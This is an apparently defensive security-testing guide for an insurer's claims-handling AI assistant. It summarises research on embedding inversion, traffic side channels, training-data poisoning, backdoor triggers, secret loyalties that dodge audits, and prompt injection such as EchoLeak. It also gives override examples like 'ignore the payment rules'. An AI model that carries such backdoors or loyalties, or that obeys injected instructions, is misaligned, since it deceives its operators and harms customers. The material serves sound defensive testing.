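Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text, can reveal the original text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. The model embeds its guess, compares the result with the target, corrects the wording and repeats the process. The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and recovered full names from clinical notes. The attacker needs the stored embeddings and access to the program that produced them. Longer passages are harder to recover.

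To test this, the team embeds several hundred invented letters, runs a published inversion method on the stored numbers and counts the names and account numbers it recovers. If an ordinary employee can download the embeddings, that is a conventional access flaw, and the insurer should restrict them as tightly as the letters. It should also delete a letter's embedding when it deletes the letter. These controls don't make the embeddings themselves less revealing, because search needs the information they contain about the text. Adding a little random noise makes inversion much less accurate, but too much also spoils the search, and an attacker can train a new inversion model on noisy embeddings.

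### Packet sizes and cache timing

A side channel leaks information through how a system behaves instead of through what it sends. Many chatbots send a reply as the model generates it, in a series of small encrypted packets. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, can record both.

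In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to distinguish encrypted conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from unrelated ones by packet sizes and timing alone. Across 28 commercial models, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a combined measure of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of target conversations found).

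The harder test simulated a stream with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, so even a 1% false positive rate would mean 100 false alarms per target. For many models, the attack still reached 100% precision while finding 5% to 20% of the targets. An eavesdropper would therefore miss most people asking about the topic, but could be confident about those flagged. The attack doesn't recover the text, and it needs examples of the chosen topic in advance. Real traffic is also more varied than the test set.

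The researchers tried adding random padding to packets, sending tokens in batches and injecting false packets. Each method reduced the leak but did not remove it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced countermeasures after the disclosure. A tester can record the traffic from a few hundred scripted conversations on two topics and check whether a simple classifier can tell the topics apart. The claims assistant sends each email whole, so there is no stream of tokens to watch. If its staff use a chat window that streams replies, that window needs the test. Switching off streaming there would close this channel, but staff would have a short wait for each reply.

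Caches create the other timing leak. When requests begin with the same text, a provider can save the model's work on that opening and reuse it, so later replies start sooner. If customers share the cache, one can submit a guessed opening and learn from a fast reply that someone else recently sent it. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu and colleagues found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI.

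The tester sends a long invented text from one account, then sends the same text from another account and times the first token of the reply. She also times replies to texts nobody has sent before, and repeats both measurements because network delays vary. If the replies to previously sent texts are consistently faster, the accounts share a cache. Giving each customer a separate cache fixes this, but saves less computation than a shared one.

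## Testing whether training data or model files have been tampered with

An attacker with read access to the folder of claim letters can steal them. With write access, they can poison the claims assistant's training data by adding examples chosen to change what it learns. This does not require access to the running system. An attacker with access to a later stage of the supply chain can replace the model file instead.

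### From a web page to the running file

Different people could alter the claims assistant's model at each stage before it answers an email.

| Stage | Who could alter it |
|---|---|
| Public text the supplier collects | Anyone who can publish a web page |
| The supplier's fine-tuning data | Employees, contractors, and users whose ratings go into training |
| The supplier's finished weights | Anyone with access to its training or release computers |
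| The download | Whoever controls the site or account that hosts the file |
| The claim letters | The insurer's staff, the contractor who prepared them, and the customers who wrote some of them |
| The file on the insurer's servers | The IT department, or an intruder with its access |

An attacker who publishes text on the web can't control whether it gets through the supplier's filters or has the intended effect. Poisoning private fine-tuning data usually requires an insider, but that insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make this comparison in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and rate nation-states as the most likely attackers. They discount ordinary criminals because ransomware and data theft pay better. However, their report is about the most advanced general-purpose models. An assistant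 that approves £500 payments offers a criminal a more direct way to make money, although a fraudster would probably try a deceptive email first.

### Degrading a model or planting a backdoor

Banerjee and Aarne call an attack that makes a model less capable "sabotage". A saboteur might scramble the policy rules in the claim letters or add random noise to the weights. Developers can usually detect the damage by comparing the model's error on a fixed test set with the figures they saved during training.

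A backdoor does not affect a model's ordinary performance. The assistant might handle every claim correctly except those that mention an invented street, "Marigold Terrace", which it always approves. A test on 10,000 past claims would not reveal the problem, because none of them would mention that street.

A trigger that occurs in many inputs does more damage, but testers are more likely to come across it, a trade-off Banerjee describes in an earlier post. Using an obscure phrase to avoid detection limits a spy who wants to corrupt software across a whole country, because few inputs will contain it. It hardly limits a fraudster, who can put the phrase in his own email.

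### The 250-document study

Until 2025, most researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and were normally trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data.

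Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. According to Anthropic's account of the study, this was followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict. For n tokens,

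perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a random choice among 50. The team compared outputs with and without the trigger on 300 test passages and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

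The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the clean data for the two smaller sizes was halved or doubled, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the extra clean text.

A fixed number of poisoned documents is more alarming than a fixed percentage because the attacker's work does not grow with the model. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would take about 155,000 documents of the size used in the study, while one person could write 250. Inspection also becomes harder as the dataset grows. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random documents from the largest model's dataset has about a 1% chance of seeing one of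 the 250.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into a training set, not the number of poisoned pages needed. It points out that someone who could guarantee one page could make that page longer. Getting poisoned text into the training set may be easier with some sources, since Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

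The backdoor made the models write gibberish, which requires no judgement, and the largest model had only 13 billion weights, compared with the 520 billion in NIST's example. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives a supplier's usual fine-tuning. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

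A later paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), fills part of that gap. A backdoor planted during initial training survived clean fine-tuning in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the planted output at most 0.06% of the time. At 4 billion weights, their average benchmark score was 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. However, the attackers poisoned 0.1% of the data, so the experiment does not show whether 250 poisoned documents would be enough.

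The fine-tuning results matter more to the insurer. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The insurer therefore can't rely on a large number of honest claim letters to make a few hundred bad ones harmless.

Clean letters may even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small poisoned dataset that failed to produce a backdoor on its own could produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Suppose every poisoned letter mentions Marigold Terrace and ends in an approval. A model trained only on those letters might learn to approve every claim. The clean letters include refusals, so the street name becomes the best explanation for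 the approvals.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A reviewer might notice 250 approvals for one street, but other methods are much harder to spot. Banerjee describes an experiment on "subliminal learning" in which researchers instructed a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on the numbers, also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. This worked only when both models started from the same base model.

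*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a version of the attack that works across different families of models. The researchers used ordinary instruction-and-answer data to pass on a preference for a target such as Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The preference still passed between models after the researchers removed every sample that mentioned the target. According to Banerjee and Aarne, even a language model given an exact description of the attack failed to filter out the poisoned samples.

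A model can also infer a backdoor when neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in its training data. In work that Banerjee summarises, researchers trained a model on the behaviour of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals.

These experiments mostly transferred preferences and personas, which is very different from making a model approve a chosen fraudster's claims. They still matter to an insurer that uses a model to write extra training letters about rare types of claim, because its team can't establish that the letters are harmless by reading them. The team should record which model wrote the letters and who controlled that model.

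### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or one executive. A claims assistant with a secret loyalty might steer drivers towards a particular chain of garages whenever it plausibly could. Unlike the Marigold Terrace backdoor, this behaviour wouldn't need a fixed trigger phrase or produce a fixed reply.

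Lamerton and Roger, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), built a limited version. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. The models were supposed to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit the politician, and to behave normally otherwise. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet them, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about a different politician.

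The researchers then diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and trained three more models with 7 billion weights. They also asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random transcripts from each mixture for how worrying they were.

| Poisoned share of the data | Suitable conversations in which the loyalty appeared | Poisoned transcripts among those rated most worrying |
|---|---|---|
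| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

The differences in the middle column are within sampling error. Poisoned examples appeared about 48,000 times in each model's training, and only the amount of clean data changed. The attack therefore still worked when poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the data, but the experiment doesn't show that an attack with few poisoned examples would work. In the same training set-up, a simple trigger phrase with a fixed reply needed fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed tens of thousands. This is a good reason not to apply the figure of 250 to complicated behaviour.

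Lamerton and Roger tried five auditing techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty or writing the start of its answer for it. None detected anything unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. With the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on the original models and about 3% on the diluted ones. An automated auditing agent drew out the behaviour in three of 300 audits of the diluted models, and in all three it had been given both the name and the kind of conversation that activated the loyalty.

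That failure was partly due to the attack itself. The loyalty often didn't appear even when the auditing agent created conditions that should have triggered it, so a real principal couldn't have relied on it either. The auditors also worked only from the models' replies, and inspecting the models' internal values might have revealed more. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes a larger gap between a model that favours someone in certain conversations and one that plans strategically on that person's behalf.

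Checking the data worked better, although the counts are tiny. At the lowest concentration, the monitor gave its top rating to one poisoned transcript and two clean ones. About three of the 100 transcripts would be expected to be poisoned, so the monitor probably caught around a third of those and wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. At those very rough rates, a set of 200,000 letters with 250 poisoned ones would produce about 80 correct alarms and 4,000 false ones. A few people could read the flagged letters in a week or two. But the poisoned conversations in the experiment openly encouraged political violence, and a letter that subtly favours a garage would be much harder to spot.

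### How strong the warning is

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks of this kind are already happening. Their main example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored it by placing malicious text in public code repositories.

The source they cite doesn't establish this. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that a prompt mentioning Pliny removed the model's restrictions while the model was offline. The paper infers that DeepSeek trained on Pliny's public collection of such prompts, but it offers no training records or confirmation from the company. It also doesn't report a test of the same prompt with an invented name, which would have shown whether the reference to Pliny mattered. Even if the inference is right, publishing prompts that a developer later collects isn't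 the same as planting them to alter a model.

Banerjee was more careful in an earlier post, which used a different model, xAI's Grok 4. Banerjee described the effect of Pliny's published prompts as inadvertent and knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories. Banerjee also found no good evidence that the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites with millions of articles aimed at AI systems, has changed models through their training. Chatbots do sometimes find its pages by web search, which is a different problem from tampered training data.

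Defenders also have some advantages. The attacker must choose the poisoned examples first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model, which is why Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". A secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, so auditors can compare how the model treats likely beneficiaries with how it treats similar people. Banerjee suggests running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could expose a backdoor and its trigger.

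Rerunning the data requires a complete record that nobody could have altered, and it won't reveal a trigger that the model inferred from examples that never contained it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) argues that developers should keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, audit the finished model and prevent anyone from swapping it for another. Its author suspects that leading developers currently do only the audits, and guesses that auditing a model's replies could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. The May experiment counts against that guess for loyalties with narrow conditions, but a model that served its principal in every conversation would give auditors many more chances to catch it.

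The defenders' case is therefore reasonably strong for a developer that keeps good records and uses them, but weak for the insurer, which bought its model from a supplier whose data it can't inspect.

### Files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also contain instructions. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, stores steps for rebuilding the saved objects, and those steps can call functions on the computer. A tampered file can therefore copy passwords or open a connection to an attacker as soon as someone loads it. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout.

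Many models come with separate program files that define their architecture, and the loading software may run those too. Code hidden there could act during fine-tuning, for example by making the model memorise account numbers that an outsider could later extract with ordinary questions. Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't protect against this. The insurer should read the code, keep to the version it has read, and run the first load on an isolated computer, though none of these steps would find a backdoor in the weights themselves.

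### What a hash or signature proves

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one weight in a model file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash of a customer's copy matches the one the supplier published, the two files are the same. But an intruder who controls the download page could replace both the file and the published hash.

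A digital signature deals with that problem. The supplier signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the training was clean. If a supplier unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned documents and then signed it, the signature would still be valid.

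Banerjee recommends a fuller record, with signed details of how a developer trained the model and on what data, and hashes at each stage. This still doesn't prove that the data was harmless, but if somebody later discovers a poisoned source, the developer can use the record to find which models used that source.

Hashes also change for legitimate reasons. Fine-tuning the weights or compressing them to run on cheaper hardware alters the file, so the hash of the insurer's finished file will never match the supplier's. The insurer has to record a new hash as soon as each approved step ends. A hash first calculated six months later can't show whether someone changed the file in the meantime.

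### A four-day test

The assessment plan sets aside two tester-days for altered claim letters and two for the supplier's files. Changes that authorised staff make to the live system's instructions need a separate test.

On the first day, the team uses a program to compare all 200,000 training letters with the originals in the filing system. It checks every letter because, if someone had altered 250 of them, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 6% chance of including one. The comparison can't catch a poisoned letter that a customer really sent, because it would match the original. The team also lists every account that can write to the training folder and asks the supplier where its data came from, noting in the report if the supplier won't answer.

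The same day, a tester uses an ordinary employee's account to add one harmless, made-up letter containing a distinctive phrase to the folder for the next fine-tuning. The team tracks the letter through the preparation steps to see whether anyone rejects it, questions it or records its arrival. If it reaches the final training file, the team has shown that an employee could poison the model. The team then removes the letter before any real training run.

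On the second day, one tester plants a harmless backdoor in private copies of the model that will not be put into service. She writes letters containing an invented phrase and pairs them with replies that end in an odd closing line. One copy is trained overnight on 50 of these letters and another on 250, each mixed with the full set of real letters because Clarke and colleagues showed that testing the poison alone could make it look weaker than it is. She then measures how often the closing line appears with the phrase, without it and with a similar phrase, which gives the insurer a result for its own system.

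On the third day, the team checks the supplier's signature on the model file, compares the hashes of the download, the staging copy, the live file and the backups, and looks for anything that could run code. It then replaces the staging file with a copy in which one weight has changed very slightly, and restarts the system. If the software loads the file without an error or warning, an intruder could replace the entire model in the same way.

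On the fourth day, a tester who doesn't know the planted phrase looks for triggers in the private copies and the live model. He runs all the claim letters through each of these models and the supplier's original, then reads the replies that differ most. This would take a lot of computing for a supplier with trillions of tokens, but it is manageable for 200,000 letters. He also tries possible triggers, such as unusual wording that recurs in the letters, names of companies that might benefit, and particular dates.

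A tester can also scan the weights for a backdoor trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by traces left in the weights, without running the model. It ranked a token from the real trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But both test models were small, and attackers who knew about the method could train a model so that the overall ranking missed the trigger.

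### The triggers nobody tried

There are too many possible triggers to test them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion sequences of three tokens, and testing a million a second would take more than a year. Triggers can be much longer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Inspecting a model's internal values can also fail to reveal a trigger. Simple classifiers applied to those values in Gaperon-8B still classified the language as English through much of the network after the trigger, so a defence that searched there for signs of French would have missed it.

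Testing more ordinary emails doesn't solve the problem. If 10,000 random emails produce no bad result, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of such emails would produce one. That figure applies only to emails like the ones tested. An attacker picks a secret phrase that ordinary customers never write and needs to send it only once.

The planted backdoors at least show how good the search was. If the tester found the one planted with 250 letters but missed the one planted with 50, he should report both results beside the result for the live model, along with the number of phrases he tried. The insurer could then take "no backdoor found" to mean that the search would probably have caught a crude attack on its letters. The supplier's model could still contain a backdoor, so the payment software should check every claim itself.

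## Testing whether inputs can redirect a running system

An attacker who can't reach the claims assistant's training data or model files can still attack it through its inputs. The weights and code stay as the insurer approved them, so comparing file hashes won't detect the attack. The input may be an adversarial example, which exploits the arithmetic inside a model, or a prompt injection, which is often a few ordinary sentences.

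### Small changes that add up

Suppose the insurer adds an image classifier that sorts customers' photographs into damaged and undamaged cars. To the classifier f, a photograph is a list of brightness values x. An attacker looks for a change δ that makes the classifier as wrong as possible about the correct answer y:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

L measures the classifier's error, and ε is the most that any single brightness value may change. A small ε keeps the altered photograph looking the same to a person.

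The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each brightness value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The change δ adds w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … to that score. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. The total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

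A 100 by 100 pixel greyscale photograph has 10,000 values. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and the attacker changes every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, nobody would notice a change of 0.01. A photograph of an undamaged car that scored −0.6 now scores 0.4, so a classifier that reports damage for any score above zero would report the car as damaged.

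Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because most of the changes cancel out. Its typical effect is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's. A tester who adds random noise to a thousand photographs and sees no errors has therefore learned very little about a deliberate attack.

A deep network is roughly linear over small enough changes to its input. The attacker can therefore use the gradient in place of a linear model's weights, recalculating it after each small step.

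In the linear case, it is also possible to guarantee that some inputs are safe. No change within the limit can move the score by more than 1.0, so a photograph that scores 1.5 is safe from every such attack, including those not yet invented. Calculating a useful bound on the score change is much harder for a large network. Developers more commonly use adversarial training, which adds altered examples with the correct answers to the training data. This makes attacks harder but provides no guarantee, and it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

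The position in 2026 is not much better than in 2025, when Sinha and colleagues saw little progress. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, even ones very similar to its training data, and that nobody knows how to eliminate the risk that attackers will exploit this. This is a general assessment of AI models, not a measurement of image classifiers.

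The attack is probably a minor worry for the insurer, because a fraudster has no reason to limit how much he changes a photograph and can simply send a picture of somebody else's dented car.

### Why parameterised queries have no equivalent

Text can't be changed by 0.01, because a token is either there or not. An attacker can search for strange strings of tokens that mislead a language model, but writing an instruction is usually easier.

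Many security testers compare this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A web form that asks for a policy number usually passes the answer to a database, which takes commands in a language called SQL. Badly written software pastes whatever the customer typed into a command, so if she types a piece of SQL, the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the database a command with a marked gap and supplying the customer's text separately. The database has already fixed the command's structure, so the text cannot change it.

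Suppose a recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. This resembles SQL injection, but David C warns testers against relying on the comparison. The developer cannot pass the CV to the model separately from the instructions, because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens.

He proposes treating the model as a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be a poor use of a language model.

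His history of SQL injection is also a warning. People first described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches passed before better defaults made it rare. Companies are again connecting a vulnerable component to all their systems, and prompt injection may have no fix equivalent to the parameterised query.

Today's language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. This doesn't prove that training could never produce a very dependable substitute, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated.

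### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker talks to the system and tries to override the operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the system will read for someone else, such as a web page or a shared document.

The same email to the insurer could be a direct or an indirect injection. If the assistant replies to customers itself, a customer who writes "ignore the payment rules" is attempting a direct injection. If a claims handler asks the assistant to summarise the morning's inbox, the same sentence is an indirect injection. The difference can affect the result because developers train models to treat text from a user and text from a document differently. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model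 resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The insurer's testers should therefore find out how the software presents an email to the model and test it that way.

A jailbreak gets a model to break its content rules, for example to explain how to make a weapon. The person who asks for the text also receives it, and the model needs no tools. Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to injection don't always improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports injection results similar to or better than those of its predecessor, Opus 5, on every test. But when tested as an agent, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared.

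Prompt injection is often confused with getting a model to break its content rules. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives success rates of up to 88.3% for attacks spread over several messages. The study groups its attacks by content type, such as hate speech and specialised advice, which suggests that it mostly measured violations of content rules. An insurer can't use that figure to judge whether an email could make a system move money.

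### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows how an integrity failure can cause a confidentiality loss. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. An outsider could email an employee instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it might retrieve that email along with internal files. The instructions could then make the model put internal information into a web address that the employee's software opened automatically, sending the information to the attacker. As Cross notes, the attack needed no action from the victim.

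Copilot was allowed to read the files for that employee, so no access check failed. The outsider had changed what Copilot did with them. Preventing the software from opening such addresses is a conventional fix that would close this route, but the model would still follow instructions in strangers' emails.

The claims assistant can leak information even more simply, through the letters it is meant to send. The test with two invented customers can cover this if the tester also asks the assistant to include the earlier correspondence in its reply. If the second customer's phrase appears in the reply, the team should record both that the email redirected the model and that the software gave the model another customer's file.

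### Injection rates in late 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that provides the most detailed public evidence. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025 or earlier, in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contained planted instructions for the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A few scenarios checked only one of these conditions.

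Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. They had advantages that a real fraudster would lack, because they saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call to target, but they couldn't send a second message after seeing the first one fail. Staff from several of the companies whose models were in the competition co-wrote the paper.

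Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, also maintains a fixed benchmark of indirect injections. The July figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The December figures come from Gray Swan's new public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

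| Model | Published in 2026 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December | 94.3% |

The test may have changed between July and December, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 is better than Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also depends on the number of attempts, and was 0.2% for Opus 5 with one attempt instead of 15.

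Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The model at 94.3% is Nvidia's, so that result shows no sign of favouritism.

The insurer should pay most attention to that row because it runs its model on servers it rents. iAfrica reports that models with public weights, the kind most companies run for themselves, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. The insurer therefore can't use a low figure for a closed model from Google or Anthropic to judge the model it bought.

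Results also depend on which safeguards were switched on, and iAfrica doesn't say which were active in the December tests. In Anthropic's May tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, VentureBeat reports. For Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, no attempts succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

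Safeguards don't always help much. In a test where Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, they lowered the chance of a breach within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to figures VentureBeat took from the system card. A test in which no attack succeeds can reflect the attacks the testers chose. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of a Claude coding tool in which every attack failed. A researcher then designed an attack specifically for that tool and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

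### Training a model to resist

Developers can train a model on prompt injections and reward it for ignoring them. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a real failure, and the defending models earn one when they resist and still finish their original task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a model could earn the reward by refusing to read any email.

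GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios recreated from the public competition. It also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of one item to $0.50, listing an expensive item at the same price and cancelling another customer's order. After training against GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

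Those are OpenAI's own measurements, and the results of outside attacks are less encouraging. In the July results, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. One test used direct injections and the other indirect ones, and the July comparison comes from a competitor's system card. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have improved much more against the attacker it trained with than against other attackers.

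Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training agents on more injections made them easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. A red team that passes its successful emails to a developer for training should group the ones that work for the same reason.

Training makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't rule any of them out. It takes computing time and, if the developer does it badly, makes the model refuse legitimate work. The insurer could fine-tune its own model this way, but it would then have to repeat its other tests on the fine-tuned model.

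### Detecting and marking suspicious text

A detector is a separate program, often another model, that examines incoming text and blocks suspected injections. The weakest kind checks for a list of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can avoid by rewording the instruction. A trained detector catches more reworded instructions, but an attacker can still search for wording that gets past it.

Detection is particularly difficult for an insurer because honest customers also write instructions. "Please ignore my last email and pay the repair to my new account" is a normal request from a claimant. If the insurer receives 2,000 emails a day and its detector wrongly stops 1% of them, staff must read 20 extra emails a day and 20 customers wait longer. Making the detector less sensitive reduces these false alarms but lets more attacks through.

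Developers can also mark outside text to help the model distinguish it from the operator's instructions. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting and combines it with a detector, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. David C considers marking worthwhile because it makes injection harder, but warns buyers about any product that claims to stop injection. Marking barely reduces the model's usefulness, but like detection, it doesn't guarantee protection.

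### Restricting what a misled model can do

In other designs, the developer assumes that the attack on the model will succeed and uses ordinary software to limit the damage. Rescorla describes this as current best practice.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't approve insurance payments, so a model that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule is easy to check, but it would remove the feature the insurer built the assistant for.

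Information-flow control is a finer-grained defence. The software labels each piece of data with its origin and treats anything the model produces after reading an untrusted email as untrusted too. A fixed rule then determines which tools may receive untrusted data. Microsoft has developed one such system, FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as preventing indirect injection deterministically, meaning that the protection comes from rules that give the same result every time rather than from the model's judgement.

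In its strictest form, the guarantee would be that the email has no influence on payments at all. If P(r, e) is the payment the system makes, given the insurer's records r and an email e, then

P(r, e) = P(r, e′) for every pair of emails e and e′

No assistant that handles claims by email can satisfy this requirement, because a claim for a broken window has to lead to a different payment from a thank-you note. The developer has to let emails influence payments, but keep that influence as small as possible.

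For example, the payment software could accept only a claim number from the model. It would check that the claim belongs to a customer whose identity it has verified, take the amount from a handler's recorded decision, and pay that amount once, to the account already on the policy. A malicious email might still make the model submit the wrong claim number, but any payment it caused would be one the insurer already owed to that customer.

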